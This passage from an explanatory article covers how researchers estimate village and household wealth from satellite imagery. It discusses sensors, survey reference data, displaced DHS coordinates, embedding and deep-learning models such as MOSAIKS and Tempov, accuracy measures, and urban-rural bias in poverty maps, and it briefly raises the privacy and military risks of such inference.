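# Inferring wealth, ethnicity, displacement and military activity from satellite images and other remote sensing

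## What is observed from a distance and what is inferred from it

Remote observation means recording people or places from a distance, without their taking part, by satellite, aircraft, street camera, phone network or radio receiver. The recordings consist of reflected light, radio echoes and call logs, and do not directly record income or religion. In machine learning, a program fits a rule to known examples and then applies it elsewhere. Researchers, aid agencies, companies and armed forces now use it to estimate from these recordings how poor a village is, which group lives there, whether its residents have fled and whether troops have arrived. These are sensitive attributes, meaning facts that can expose a person or group to harm or discrimination.

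Civilian observation from orbit began in 1972, when the United States launched Landsat 1. In the review *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2020) reported 713 active non-military Earth observation satellites in early 2020, three quarters of which had been in orbit for less than five years. Estimates from satellite images are in demand because data collected on the ground are sparse. A nationally representative household survey typically costs $1.5 million to $2 million, and half of African countries go at least six and a half years between surveys. Surveys are also rarer in less democratic countries.

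### What the sensors record

An imaging satellite's spatial resolution is the size of the ground area that one pixel covers, and its revisit time is the interval between images of the same place. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive sensors, which measure light or heat that the Earth reflects or emits, from active sensors such as radar, which send out their own signal and measure what returns. Passive optical cameras therefore need daylight and a clear sky, and in cloudy regions they produce usable images far less often than the satellite passes over.

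The free optical images come from two public programmes, the American Landsat and the European Sentinel-2. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), Landsat 8 and 9 record at a resolution of 30 metres, with one black-and-white band at 15 metres. Each satellite returns to the same place every 16 days, and USGS gives an eight-day revisit for the pair. Sentinel-2 records visible light at 10 metres and other bands at 20 or 60 metres, and its two satellites together pass over the same place on the equator every five days, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2015). A 10-metre pixel covers 100 square metres, more than the floor area of many houses. At that resolution, fields, main roads and the extent of a town are clear, but a single house is blurred and a car can't be made out.

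Commercial optical satellites record at about 30 centimetres. *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the University of Minnesota's Polar Geospatial Center, gives 31 centimetres for WorldView-3 and 34 for the six newer WorldView Legion satellites. Both figures apply to black-and-white images taken straight down, and the colour bands are about four times coarser. At this resolution a car is some 15 pixels long and 6 wide, and a person standing in a field is a pixel or two, too small to show a face. Vantor, the operator, advertised up to 15 revisits a day for some locations and up to 3.6 million square kilometres of images in this class a day in *Maxar Successfully Launches Fifth and Sixth WorldView Legion Satellites* (2025). That is about a fortieth of the Earth's land, so somebody has to choose where to point the cameras. Coverage has long been uneven. Burke and his co-authors found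 that in 2019, satellites sharper than one metre photographed sample sites in Africa less often than sites in the United States and Europe. Sharper images have proved hard to get. *Clarity-1* (2026), by the start-up Albedo, describes a satellite built for 10-centimetre images. Its images had become sharp enough to show cars when its steering gyroscopes failed, and the company lost contact with it nine months after launch.

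Synthetic aperture radar makes images from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. The satellite combines echoes from successive points along its path to get the detail of a much longer antenna than it carries. The images are grainy and have no colour. Sentinel-1, a European radar mission whose data are free, covers a strip 250 kilometres wide at a resolution of 5 by 20 metres in its wide-swath mode. *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* (Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that two satellites together repeat their coverage every six days. The working pair has been Sentinel-1C and 1D since ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026) announced the end of the oldest satellite's service in June.

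Commercial radar is much sharper. The Finnish company ICEYE says it has sold images at resolutions of up to 16 centimetres since September 2025 (ICEYE, 2025), and Jewett (2026), in *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, reported that it had announced a successor designed for 11 centimetres. Here too, sharper images cover less ground. ESA describes one mode that covers a swath 100 kilometres wide at up to 15 metres, while the modes that reach a metre or better on the ground cover 5 to 15 kilometres. ESA lists an average revisit time of 20 hours at the equator, but Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in slides presented for ICEYE, promise five to ten visits a day anywhere on Earth, so a buyer should ask which satellites and imaging modes such a figure assumes.

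Night-light sensors measure how brightly the ground shines after dark. NASA's *Black Marble* products use a sensor with 750-metre resolution that covers the globe every night. NASA's *Black Marble/Nighttime Lights* page describes daily maps, corrected for moonlight and atmosphere, on a grid of about 500 metres. One grid cell can hold a whole village. The Suomi NPP satellite's record starts in January 2012, but NASA set 1 November 2026 as the end of the satellite's data deliveries and directed users to two later satellites, so a long series of light readings now has to combine data from different copies of the instrument.

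Aircraft and drones fly closer to the ground than satellites and can resolve a few centimetres, but only where someone pays for the flight and has permission to make it. Cars with cameras photograph housefronts, shop signs, parked vehicles and passers-by, but only along roads, and their visits may be years apart. Phone networks log the two numbers, the time and the mast that carried the signal for each call or text. The mast places the phone within a few hundred metres in a city and often within several kilometres in the countryside. Radio receivers pick up transmissions. Those on Sentinel-1C and 1D pick up the identification signals that ships broadcast, so an analyst can compare a ship's radar echo with the name and position it transmits, and notice ships that transmit nothing.

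### Observing, inferring and acting

A cash-transfer programme might use satellite images to choose which villages receive payments. Software outlines the roofs in a village and labels most of them as thatch. A model fitted to villages where surveyors have interviewed households then estimates from the roofs that this village is poor. An official sets a cut-off, and the village goes on the payment list. Labelling a roof is observation, estimating poverty is inference, and paying is action. The same steps occur when an analyst counts trucks in a fenced yard, concludes that the yard is a garrison, and passes the coordinates to an artillery unit.

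People often run these steps together and mistake evidence for one step for evidence for the next. According to ICEYE's announcement, its software detects and classifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles with better than 90% accuracy. That figure concerns observation, and even a flawless truck detector would not show whether the trucks belong to an army or a haulage firm. Anyone can check an observation against a sharper image or by visiting the site, but checking an inference requires independent knowledge of the attribute itself, from a survey or a field report. Whether to act also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and to whom, which accuracy scores don't measure.

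Many current models make it harder to separate observation from inference because they skip the step of listing objects in the image. A convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from training images, takes in the picture and outputs a wealth score. Burke and colleagues describe this as the leading approach for satellite images where training data are plentiful. An auditor can check whether software has mislabelled a roof, but a network that goes straight from pixels to a score produces no labels to check, and it may respond to roofs, roads or the colour of the soil.

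Very different users can apply the same technique because inferring something from an image is separate from acting on it. Rolf and colleagues point out that models for assessing damage after natural disasters have military uses, and that satellite analysis that can document injustice can also support redlining, the practice of denying services to whole neighbourhoods. They add that people have no clear way to consent to, or opt out of, models that cover their land.

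### Areas, households and persons

An estimate can describe an area (this village is poor on average), a household (the family in this house is poor) or a person (the owner of this phone is poor). The data rarely show which of these applies. An image shows a building, which several families may share, and a phone record is tied to a number, which members of a family may share. Even a correct estimate of a household's wealth does not show who in the household controls the money.

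Moving from an area to the people in it is the riskiest of these shifts. In a village of ten equal-sized households, where nine live on $2 a day per person and one on $12, the average is $3. If the poverty line is $2.50, the village is above the line on average, but nine of its ten households are below it. Statisticians call the mistake of reading a group's average as a fact about its members the ecological fallacy. This village's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1, and Burke and his co-authors note that real villages can exceed 1 on economic and agricultural outcomes. The same mistake can occur with categories. If 55% of a district's residents speak one language, it is correct to call it a majority district for that language, but the label is wrong for the other 45%.

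Sharper images do not solve this problem, because the level of detail at which a model can make reliable inferences depends on its training data as well as on image resolution. Most public survey data give one location for a whole cluster of households, roughly a village or neighbourhood, and the publishers shift that location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in the countryside to protect respondents. A model trained on such data has been fitted only to village averages. It can produce an estimate for a single house, but nobody has tested that estimate. Area-level inferences can also do harm without naming anyone, which is why writers on privacy speak of group privacy, the interest of a group in not being located or profiled as a group.

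### Reference measures, proxies and embeddings

A model's reference measure is the survey, census or field record that analysts use to train or check it. Machine-learning papers often call it "ground truth", which overstates its accuracy. Where surveys do not record income, for instance, analysts usually use a wealth index, a score computed from a household's possessions and housing. The large international surveys visit a few hundred to a few thousand clusters in a country and interview 10 to 20 households in each. If households in a village vary as much as in the example above, the average of 10 of them will typically differ from the true village average by about 32%, and the average of 20 by about 22%.

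Survey answers can be wrong as well. Changing the recall period or item list in a spending survey can produce totals more than 25% below those from careful household diaries. When Burke and colleagues compared maize yields from household surveys with official government figures, region by region, in three African countries, the best correlation was 0.39, in Ethiopia, and the official yields were systematically higher.

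The review argues that published scores often understate how good the models are, because a correct prediction looks wrong when the survey figure it is compared with is wrong. The argument is right if the survey errors are random. If a model accounts for 80% of the real variation in village wealth, and a fifth of the variation in the survey figures is noise, the measured score will be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The argument fails when the errors are mostly in one direction. A model trained on inflated official crop yields will predict inflated yields and score well against the same statistics. Three of the review's four authors co-founded a company that sells such estimates, which is a reason to look for the same finding elsewhere.

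A proxy is something observable that is used to infer an attribute because the two often occur together, as paved roads and wealth do. Some proxies have a physical basis. For example, the ratio of light that leaves reflect at different wavelengths varies with the plant's health. The link between roads and nearby residents' income has no such basis, so it can hold in one place and time and fail in another. A road may serve a mine, and metal roofing handed out by an aid agency after a storm may make poor houses look prosperous. Many studies use night lights as a proxy for economic activity, but the sensors also detect gas flares, fishing fleets, lava and moonlight on snow.

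An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model summarises an image or place, reusable for many predictions. A developer first trains a network on a task that needs no survey, such as filling in hidden parts of millions of satellite images. The network then converts each tile of land into, say, 64 numbers, *z*₁ to *z*₆₄, which mean little one by one but come out similar for places that look alike. To map wealth, an analyst takes the few hundred tiles that have survey data and fits a simple formula,

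wealth ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*z*₆₄,

choosing the constant *b* and the weights *w* that come closest to the survey, and then applies it to every other tile. Replacing the wealth column with another attribute takes minutes. Embeddings therefore make mapping cheap for a ministry with little survey data, and just as cheap for anyone who holds a few hundred locations of a persecuted group and wants to look for more.

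### Measures of accuracy

The last four rows of the table use one example, in which a programme examines 1,000 households, of which 100 are poor, and flags 120, of which 60 are poor.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Share of the variation in the reference measure that the predictions account for; 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average | Guessing the average gives squared errors that total 100, the model's total 30: R² = 0.70 |
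| Rank correlation | How closely the predicted order of places matches the reference order; 1 is a perfect match | Five villages, with only the two poorest swapped: 0.90 |
| AUC | Chance that a random true case scores above a random false one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | True cases score 0.9 and 0.4, false ones 0.6 and 0.1; the true case wins 3 of 4 pairings: 0.75 |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true | 60 of 120: 0.50 |
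| Recall | Share of true cases that are flagged | 60 of 100: 0.60 |
| Exclusion error | Share of people who should receive a benefit but are not selected; 1 minus recall | 40 of 100: 0.40 |
| Base rate | How common the attribute is among all cases examined | 100 of 1,000: 0.10 |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The programme in the table finds 60% of poor households and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 that are not poor, or one in 15. At the same rates, in a region where only 10 households in 1,000 are poor, the model would find 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag 66 of the other 990. Precision would fall from 50% to about 8%, while recall and AUC would not change. The things that most interest armies and police, such as hidden garrisons, are usually rare.

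R² can also mislead because it measures fit only at the level at which it is computed. Suppose that a model predicts the average consumption of every village perfectly, so that R² is 1, and that an agency pays every household in villages whose average falls below $2.50. The village of nine poor households and one rich one has an average of $3 and gets nothing, so the exclusion error there is 100%.

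## Building a wealth map from satellite images

A wealth map estimates the wealth of every populated grid cell in a country, although surveyors have visited only a few hundred or a few thousand places in it. To make one, an analyst chooses a reference measure of wealth, pairs each surveyed village with an image, reduces the images to a manageable set of numbers and fits a model that predicts the survey measure from those numbers. The analyst then applies the model to the rest of the country and averages the results over districts. The choice of measure and the pairing of villages with images limit how accurate the map can be, however good the model is.

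### Choosing a reference measure

Governments usually define poverty in money. A household is poor if its income or consumption falls below a set line, as Tan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Poverty Mapping* (2026). Most wealth maps of Africa use a wealth index instead, because their labels come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which do not measure consumption. The DHS programme has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984.

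Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, built their index from answers about rooms, electricity, water, toilets, floors and possessions such as a radio or a car. The usual formula for one household is

index = *w*₁(*x*₁ − *m*₁)/*s*₁ + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *m*₂)/*s*₂ + …

where *x*₁ is the household's answer to the first question, and *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of that answer across all households. The weights *w* are those of the first principal component. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, these make the index vary most from household to household. Possessions that tend to occur together, such as electricity and a television, therefore get large weights, whatever they cost. The International Wealth Index uses a fixed scale from 0, for a household with none of the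 listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them. A household that has reached 100 cannot score higher, however rich it becomes.

Assets have two advantages. They reflect a household's long-run position with less noise than a month's spending does, and public surveys record them together with a location. The drawback is that an asset index does not show how many people fall below a monetary poverty line. Across six surveys in three countries, Yeh and his co-authors found an r² of 0.50 between their index and village consumption. (r² is the squared correlation. It differs from R² in that it ignores a constant error, such as a model that places every village ten points too high.)

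Official poverty rates are based on consumption, but few public surveys include both consumption and location, and the consumption figures are noisy. Burke and colleagues found that models usually predict consumption less well than assets. Income is an option where it has been recorded on a large scale. *Beyond surveys* (2025) describes a township map of rural China fitted to 180,000 questionnaires on income, property and consumption, and *Deep learning with satellite images enables high-resolution income estimation* (Abbate, Gasparini and colleagues, 2026) maps income in Buenos Aires. For most low-income countries, the asset index is the only practical choice, and it is better suited to ranking places than to counting the poor.

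### Matching villages to images

DHS shifts every cluster's location by a random distance in a random direction before publishing it. Burgert, Colston and colleagues (2013), in *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy*, give the limits as 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, though one in every hundred rural clusters can move up to 10. In their tests, the area a cluster could have been shifted within held 2 to 18 times as many households as the surveyed area alone.

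The most common way to handle the shifts in published survey locations is to use a large image. Yeh et al. cut out a square of 224 by 224 Landsat pixels, or 6.72 kilometres a side, around each published point and assumed that the village lay somewhere inside. But the nearest edge is only 3.36 kilometres from the centre, so if the shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 5 kilometres, about one rural cluster in four lies outside its square. When the village is inside, most of the square's 45 square kilometres shows other land. To estimate how much the shifts reduce accuracy, Yeh et al. shifted the points further, recorded how much the scores fell, and extrapolated back to no shift. They estimated a loss of about 0.07 in r².

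Averaging over a larger area includes more of the true locations but blurs them further. *Conditional probability and ratio‐based approaches for mapping the coverage of multi‐dose vaccines*, which used Nigeria's 2018 survey, averaged its map data over circles with a radius of 2 kilometres around urban points and 5 kilometres around rural ones. Each rural circle covered 79 square kilometres. In cities even a small shift in location can matter, because a rich district and a slum may be a few hundred metres apart.

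Pettersson and Daoud (2025), in *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping*, tried to model the shift in survey coordinates directly. They trained the model on every listed settlement that could have been the true location, dividing the survey score among them by probability. R² fell from 0.55 to 0.47. They attribute the drop to gaps in the list of settlements and to weights that ignored population, which matters because surveys sample large places more often. Their formula also treated every point in the circle as equally likely. Under the DHS rule, half of the true locations lie within half the maximum distance, which is a quarter of the circle's area.

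The best remedy is to get the real coordinates, which usually means working with a statistics office or the World Bank. The choice of image dates also matters. Yeh's team took the median of all cloud-free pixels over three years, which removes clouds and seasonal variation but also blurs anything that changed during those years.

### Turning images into features

A square of 224 by 224 pixels in six colour bands holds about 300,000 numbers, far too many for fitting a model to a few thousand surveyed villages. The next step reduces them to a shorter list of numbers, called features.

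The oldest feature is a single number, a place's brightness at night. The data are free and global, but Yeh et al. found that brightness had an r² of only about 0.3 with asset wealth. The poorest regions are almost uniformly dark, so brightness barely distinguishes a poor village from a very poor one.

Burke and colleagues describe how Neal Jean and co-authors used night lights less directly in 2016. Jean's team had fewer than 500 survey observations, too few to train a network with millions of adjustable weights. But brightness readings exist for every place on Earth, so they trained a network to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. They then took the numbers the network computed internally while making its predictions, and fitted a simple regression from those numbers to the survey. This is transfer learning, in which a developer trains a model on a task with plentiful labels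 and reuses it for one with few. Its weakness here is that training rewards the network only for what helps to predict brightness.

In 2020, Yeh and his co-authors trained networks to predict wealth directly instead of using transfer learning. They trained one network on daytime Landsat images and another on night lights, using 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, and combined the two. In countries left out of the training, the predictions reached an average r² of 0.70, and no country fell below 0.50. This direct approach beat transfer learning even when trained on only 5% of the villages. Either network alone did almost as well as the two combined. Simply assigning each place the average wealth of places with similar night lights came close too. Much of what the networks detected was probably how built-up a place was.

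The same year Rolf, Proctor and colleagues, in *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020), showed that the features need no training at all. Their method, MOSAIKS, works as follows:

1. Cut several thousand small patches at random from a collection of satellite images.
2. Slide each patch across a new image and record how closely each spot resembles it.
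3. Average those records over the whole image, which gives one number per patch.
4. Fit a regression from these numbers to whatever the user wants to predict.

Using 8,192 patches and 100,000 images of the United States, each covering about a square kilometre, MOSAIKS achieved an R² of 0.91 for forest cover, 0.72 for population density, 0.52 for house prices and 0.45 for average income with a single set of features. A trained network's R² was only 0.04 higher on average, and the network took 7.9 hours per task, against about seven minutes for MOSAIKS on an ordinary workstation. Both methods left about half of the variation in income unexplained. The team suggests that this remainder depends on factors satellites cannot record, such as tax policy and school districts.

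Current work mostly uses models pretrained on unlabelled images. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained theirs to fill in the hidden 75% of images from about 300,000 African locations before using survey data. Other groups publish the embeddings their models produce. According to *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (2026), AlphaEarth Foundations produces 64 numbers for every 10-metre square. Pettersson and Daoud fitted a small network to these numbers for about 16,600 survey clusters and reached the R² of 0.55 mentioned above. Their data took up 45.6 megabytes, while the equivalent Sentinel-2 images would have taken up 51.5 gigabytes, and each model trained within 15 minutes.

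Better features have done little to raise the reported scores. Pettersson, Bailie and their co-authors reached an R² of 0.75 and listed eight recent papers with scores from 0.56 to 0.76. These scores are only roughly comparable because the papers use different surveys and tests, but the 2020 result was already in this range. Noise in the surveys may explain part of the plateau, and the rest may be due to differences in wealth that images don't show.

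Some groups combine satellite images with other data. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) added topographic maps and data from phone networks and Facebook, and covered 135 countries at a resolution of 2.4 kilometres. These extra data are often missing in the poorest places. The paper reported that its model explained 56% to 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on the test.

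### Fitting the formula and averaging the results

With thousands of features and perhaps a thousand villages, an ordinary regression can match the survey exactly and still predict badly elsewhere. Analysts therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ(surveyed wealth − predicted wealth)² + *λ*Σ*w*².

The second term penalises large weights. The analyst picks the penalty *λ* by trying several values and checking each on villages left out of the fit.

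Ridge regression leaves the features as they are, while fine-tuning also adjusts the network that produces them. Fine-tuning needs more computing and can overfit a small survey, but it often gives better maps. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Malawi and found fine-tuning more accurate at every sample size. A linear formula on frozen features reached an average R² of 0.39 at best, and with features from Prithvi, another satellite model, R² stayed near or below zero. A ministry that wants a quick first map can start from published embeddings, but the map will probably be less accurate.

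The fitted model then produces a score for every grid cell, but a single cell's score is usually too uncertain to act on. Pettersson, Bailie and their co-authors computed a range for each neighbourhood that contains the true value 90% of the time. Even with an R² of 0.75, the typical range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point scale. Around the average score, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

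Averaging estimates over a district reduces error, because errors that are unrelated from village to village partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error of an average over 25 villages is a fifth of that for one village. In Yeh's held-out countries, the average r² rose from 0.70 for villages to 0.83 for districts. Errors that all the villages share do not cancel, so a model that overrates the wealth of a whole region will overrate its districts just as much.

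A district's average score should weight each cell by its population. Suppose a district consists of one cell with 90,000 people and a score of 50, and another with 10,000 people and a score of 20. The weighted average is 47, while the unweighted average is 35. The weights come from a population map, which adds its own errors. Burke and colleagues compared three widely used population maps in Africa and found an average correlation between them of only 0.45 at a scale of one kilometre, but almost perfect agreement over areas 100 kilometres across. Population weights are therefore least reliable for small districts.

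### Tempov, a worked example from 2026

Zheng and his colleagues at Stanford and the World Bank designed their model, Tempov, to track changes in wealth as well as its level. A field looks green in one month and brown in another, and a model can mistake the difference for a change in wealth. To prevent this, they collected three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements around the world. Each pair shows the same place in different seasons of the same year, so its wealth has hardly changed between the two images.

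Pretraining used two copies of the network, a "teacher" and a "student", and no survey data. The teacher processed the image from one season, and the student processed the image from the other season and smaller cropped images. Training adjusted the student to make its output match the teacher's, and the teacher's weights were a slowly moving average of the student's. After 800,000 steps, the network produced similar numbers for a place regardless of season.

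Fine-tuning then adapts the network to predict wealth. Zheng and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and added a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a large table of weights, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* is 1,024 by 1,024, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction has about 16,000 numbers to fit instead of a million, so a small survey can provide enough data.

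The model also predicts its own uncertainty. For each village it gives an estimate *ŷ* and a variance *σ*², and training minimises

log *σ*² + (*y* − *ŷ*)²/*σ*²,

where *y* is the surveyed value. Suppose the estimate is off by 2. With a variance of 1 the penalty is 4, and with a variance of 4 it is about 2.4. The model thus does better to mark a village as uncertain than to bend its whole formula to fit one odd survey value, which may simply be wrong.

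The main tests used full population censuses from Malawi (2008 and 2018) and Mozambique (2007 and 2017), which cover the same places twice with accurate location data. The figures are R² on areas left out of training.

| Labels used for training | Predicted quantity | Malawi | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full census | Wealth in the earlier year | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Full census | Wealth in the later year | 0.85 | 0.73 |
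| Full censuses of both years | Change over the decade | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Full later census, 5% of the earlier one | Wealth in the earlier year | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Full later census, 5% of the earlier one | Change over the decade | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| No model: comparison of the two censuses | Wealth in one year from the other | 0.42 | −0.71 |

The last row shows why countries need newer estimates. Mozambique's negative R² means that the old census predicted wealth ten years later less accurately than assuming every place had average wealth.

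The scores of 0.69 and 0.46 for change are the most striking, because other models often scored near zero on the same test. They show that Landsat images contain information about change. But a country with two full censuses already has data on how its villages changed. With only 5% of the earlier labels, the score for change falls to about 0.3, which is closer to what most users could expect.

Scarce labels are a problem mainly because the link between appearance and wealth shifts over time and between countries. A place with a given density of roofs and roads may have few phones in 2008 and many in 2018. When Zheng and colleagues applied the model to a new year without new labels, its score could drop sharply, but adding 5% of the new census restored much of the loss. A small, recent survey is therefore more useful than its size suggests. With the 2008 census and 144 surveyed locations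 from 2016, Tempov performed as well as other satellite models did with the whole survey, which had ten times as many locations.

The Africa-wide model used 42,993 DHS clusters from 34 countries and reached an R² of 0.63 and an r² of 0.68. Separate models for each country did about equally well, at 0.64. When the model predicted wealth in a country without using any of that country's surveys, r² stayed above 0.65 but the absolute levels were less reliable, so such a map is better for ranking a country's villages by wealth than for estimating how poor they are. Much of the gap between 0.63 and the census results is probably due to the labels, since the DHS interviews only a few households per cluster and shifts the locations.

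The maps show wealth across Africa in 2015 and 2025 in 6-kilometre cells, and took about three hours to compute. The map of change between the two years deserves more caution than the maps of wealth in each year. Zheng and colleagues found that it broadly agreed with trends in national income per person in eight countries, but that comparison cannot show whether the model is right about which villages became richer or poorer.

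### Why change is harder to predict than level

Villages differ far more from one another than any one of them changes in a few years. In Yeh's data, the average change was 0.08 standard deviations of the index. When an analyst subtracts one survey from another to measure this change, the errors in both surveys add up.

Suppose that true wealth varies between villages with a variance of 1 and that each survey adds random noise with a variance of 0.25. A model that predicted true wealth perfectly would have an R² of 1/1.25, or 0.80, when tested against the survey. Suppose also that true changes in wealth have a variance of 0.16. The difference between two surveys contains the noise of both, 0.50 in all, so a model that predicted true changes perfectly would have an R² of 0.16/0.66, or 0.24.

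Measuring change over time is also hard because DHS draws new clusters each round and rarely returns to the same place. Yeh's team therefore used the World Bank's Living Standards Measurement Study as well, which interviews the same households repeatedly, though only about six per village. Their models explained 15% to 17% of the change in the index. Night lights alone explained less than 1%, because they barely changed in the places sampled. *The Local Economic Impact of Mineral Mining in Africa* (2021) reported a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and surveyed change, an r² of 0.12.

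The definition of change also affects the score. *SustainBench* (2021), a collection of test data, offers two versions. One computes the wealth index in each year and subtracts. The other subtracts the survey answers first and then builds an index from the differences, so the largest weights go to the assets that households are gaining or losing. On this second version Yeh's r² rose to 0.35, and to about 0.5 for whole districts. The second version is easier to predict and isn't the same as a rise in wealth on the ordinary index, so a buyer comparing two products needs to know which version each one reports.

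Tempov's higher scores come partly from better labels. A census counts every household, which removes the sampling noise, and ten years allow larger changes than three or four. But the rival models had the same labels, so training on pairs of seasons probably helped too.

### Estimating the wealth of single households

There is much less evidence on how well these methods work for households than for villages. *Estimating Household-Level Economic Characteristics from High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Soman, Constenla-Villoslada and colleagues) uses a large survey in Bangladesh to compare networks that predict a score directly from pixels with methods that first extract visible characteristics of a home. In one square kilometre, living standards varied about as much among the 41 surveyed households as across the entire survey region. A map with a resolution of one kilometre gives all 41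 the same score.

Giving every household its village's estimate lowers a model's R² from *V* across villages to *ρ* × *V* across households, where *ρ* is the share of all variation in household wealth that lies between villages. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *V* is 0.7, the household R² is 0.35. To do better, a model has to detect differences between neighbours.

That requires much sharper images. *Predicting household socioeconomic position in Mozambique using satellite and household imagery* (2024) used commercial images with 30-centimetre pixels and cropped two squares around each home, one 25 metres wide to show the dwelling and one 100 metres wide to show its surroundings. The smaller square covers less ground than a single Landsat pixel. The researchers also photographed the homes from the ground, which captures details that no satellite can but loses the main advantage of remote observation because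 someone has to visit.

Even a sharp image shows little of what a wealth index contains. It can show a roof, a yard and perhaps a car, but not a refrigerator, a radio, a floor or a flush toilet. Neighbours often build with the same materials. A household's survey score also rests on one set of answers, so its errors don't average out as they would across several households.

Training data are the other obstacle to estimating wealth household by household. DHS publishes no household locations, so a team needs its own survey with exact coordinates, which are themselves sensitive. Pettersson, Bailie and their co-authors give this as one reason for working with neighbourhoods. They also cite the limits of the images and note that aid programmes often choose areas first, then use other means to choose households.

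Images of individual houses have been more useful for comparing groups than for making decisions about single families. Burke and colleagues describe a study in Kenya in which a model rated housing quality in high-resolution images to estimate the effect of a randomised cash-transfer programme. The researcher checked the estimate against a ground survey. Such a comparison needs only the average difference between the families who received money and those who did not, so errors about single houses largely cancel out, which doesn't happen when the decision is about one family.

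## Testing a wealth map before relying on it

Developers usually report one national score for a wealth map, but a map with a good national score can still have errors that matter for a particular use. Most of the checks in this section need only one table, which an auditor should ask for first. For each surveyed place, it lists the location, whether the place is urban or rural, its survey value, and the value the model predicted when trained without that place.

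### Towns and countryside

Suppose that half of a country's places are urban and that every urban place is richer than every rural one. A model that could only distinguish urban from rural places, and ordered the places within each group at random, would reach a national rank correlation of 0.75. Its rank correlation within each group would be 0.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how close real maps come to this. They used survey data from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States, and matched each surveyed area with MOSAIKS features from 2019 images. In each country they fitted a ridge regression to a random 75% of the areas, predicted wealth in the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. They scored the predictions separately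 for the whole country, its urban areas and its rural areas.

National rank correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the urban or rural correlation, or both, was more than 0.09 below the national one. Urban areas were harder to rank in seven countries, and rural areas were harder in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

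Aiken and her co-authors trained a second model to predict only whether an area was urban, and ranked areas by its output as if it measured wealth.

| Country | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth: predicted wealth | Rank correlation with surveyed wealth: predicted chance of being urban |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 |
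| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In Honduras, Indonesia and Peru, a map of how urban each place looks ranks places by wealth almost as well as the wealth map does. In India and the United States, wealth and urban status are only weakly linked, so the wealth model must be responding mostly to something else. If a city government buys a national map with a rank correlation of 0.8 to find its poorest neighbourhoods, the correlation within the city may be closer to 0.5.

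The direction of the errors also matters. In all ten countries, the models on average underestimated urban wealth and overestimated rural wealth. Aiken and colleagues then simulated a programme that picks the poorest 20% of areas. In eight countries, using satellite predictions instead of survey data cut the rural share of the chosen areas by one to five percentage points. In Peru, it fell from 97% to 92%. The rural share rose from 90% to 94% in the Philippines and from 50% to 52% in the United States.

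To test whether these shifts came from satellite images in particular, they added random noise to the true wealth figures until the errors were as large as the model's, then ran the selection again. In the Philippines and the United States, noise alone shifted the selection away from rural areas, while the satellite model shifted it towards them. They attribute this to the model associating built-up land with wealth and so overlooking the urban poor. An auditor can repeat this test without new data.

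They also tried two repairs. The first adds one constant to every urban prediction and another to every rural one, so that each group's average matches the survey. The second leaves the predictions unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group, so that each gets the share of places the survey would give it. With the surveys' own urban and rural labels, separate cut-offs brought the shares close to the correct ones in every country. Adding constants helped in many countries, but it always moved the selection towards rural areas, which can make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States. It also created a new error in Mexico. When the labels were satellite predictions, neither repair helped much.

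Even with perfect labels, neither repair improves the ranking within towns or within the countryside, because adding the same number to every urban area's wealth estimate leaves their order unchanged. An aid programme that uses a recalibrated map can therefore give cities the right share of the money but still fund the wrong neighbourhoods.

### Predictions that are too close to the average

If two villages look the same from above, but one scores 10 on the wealth index and the other 30, the prediction that minimises squared error is 20 for both. Across thousands of villages, this makes poor places look richer than they are and rich places poorer. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it affects any model trained to minimise squared error.

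In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) found that models in East Africa overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector. The models underestimated it in richer, more urban and more diversified economies. Models that accounted for location were more accurate overall but little better where the errors had been largest.

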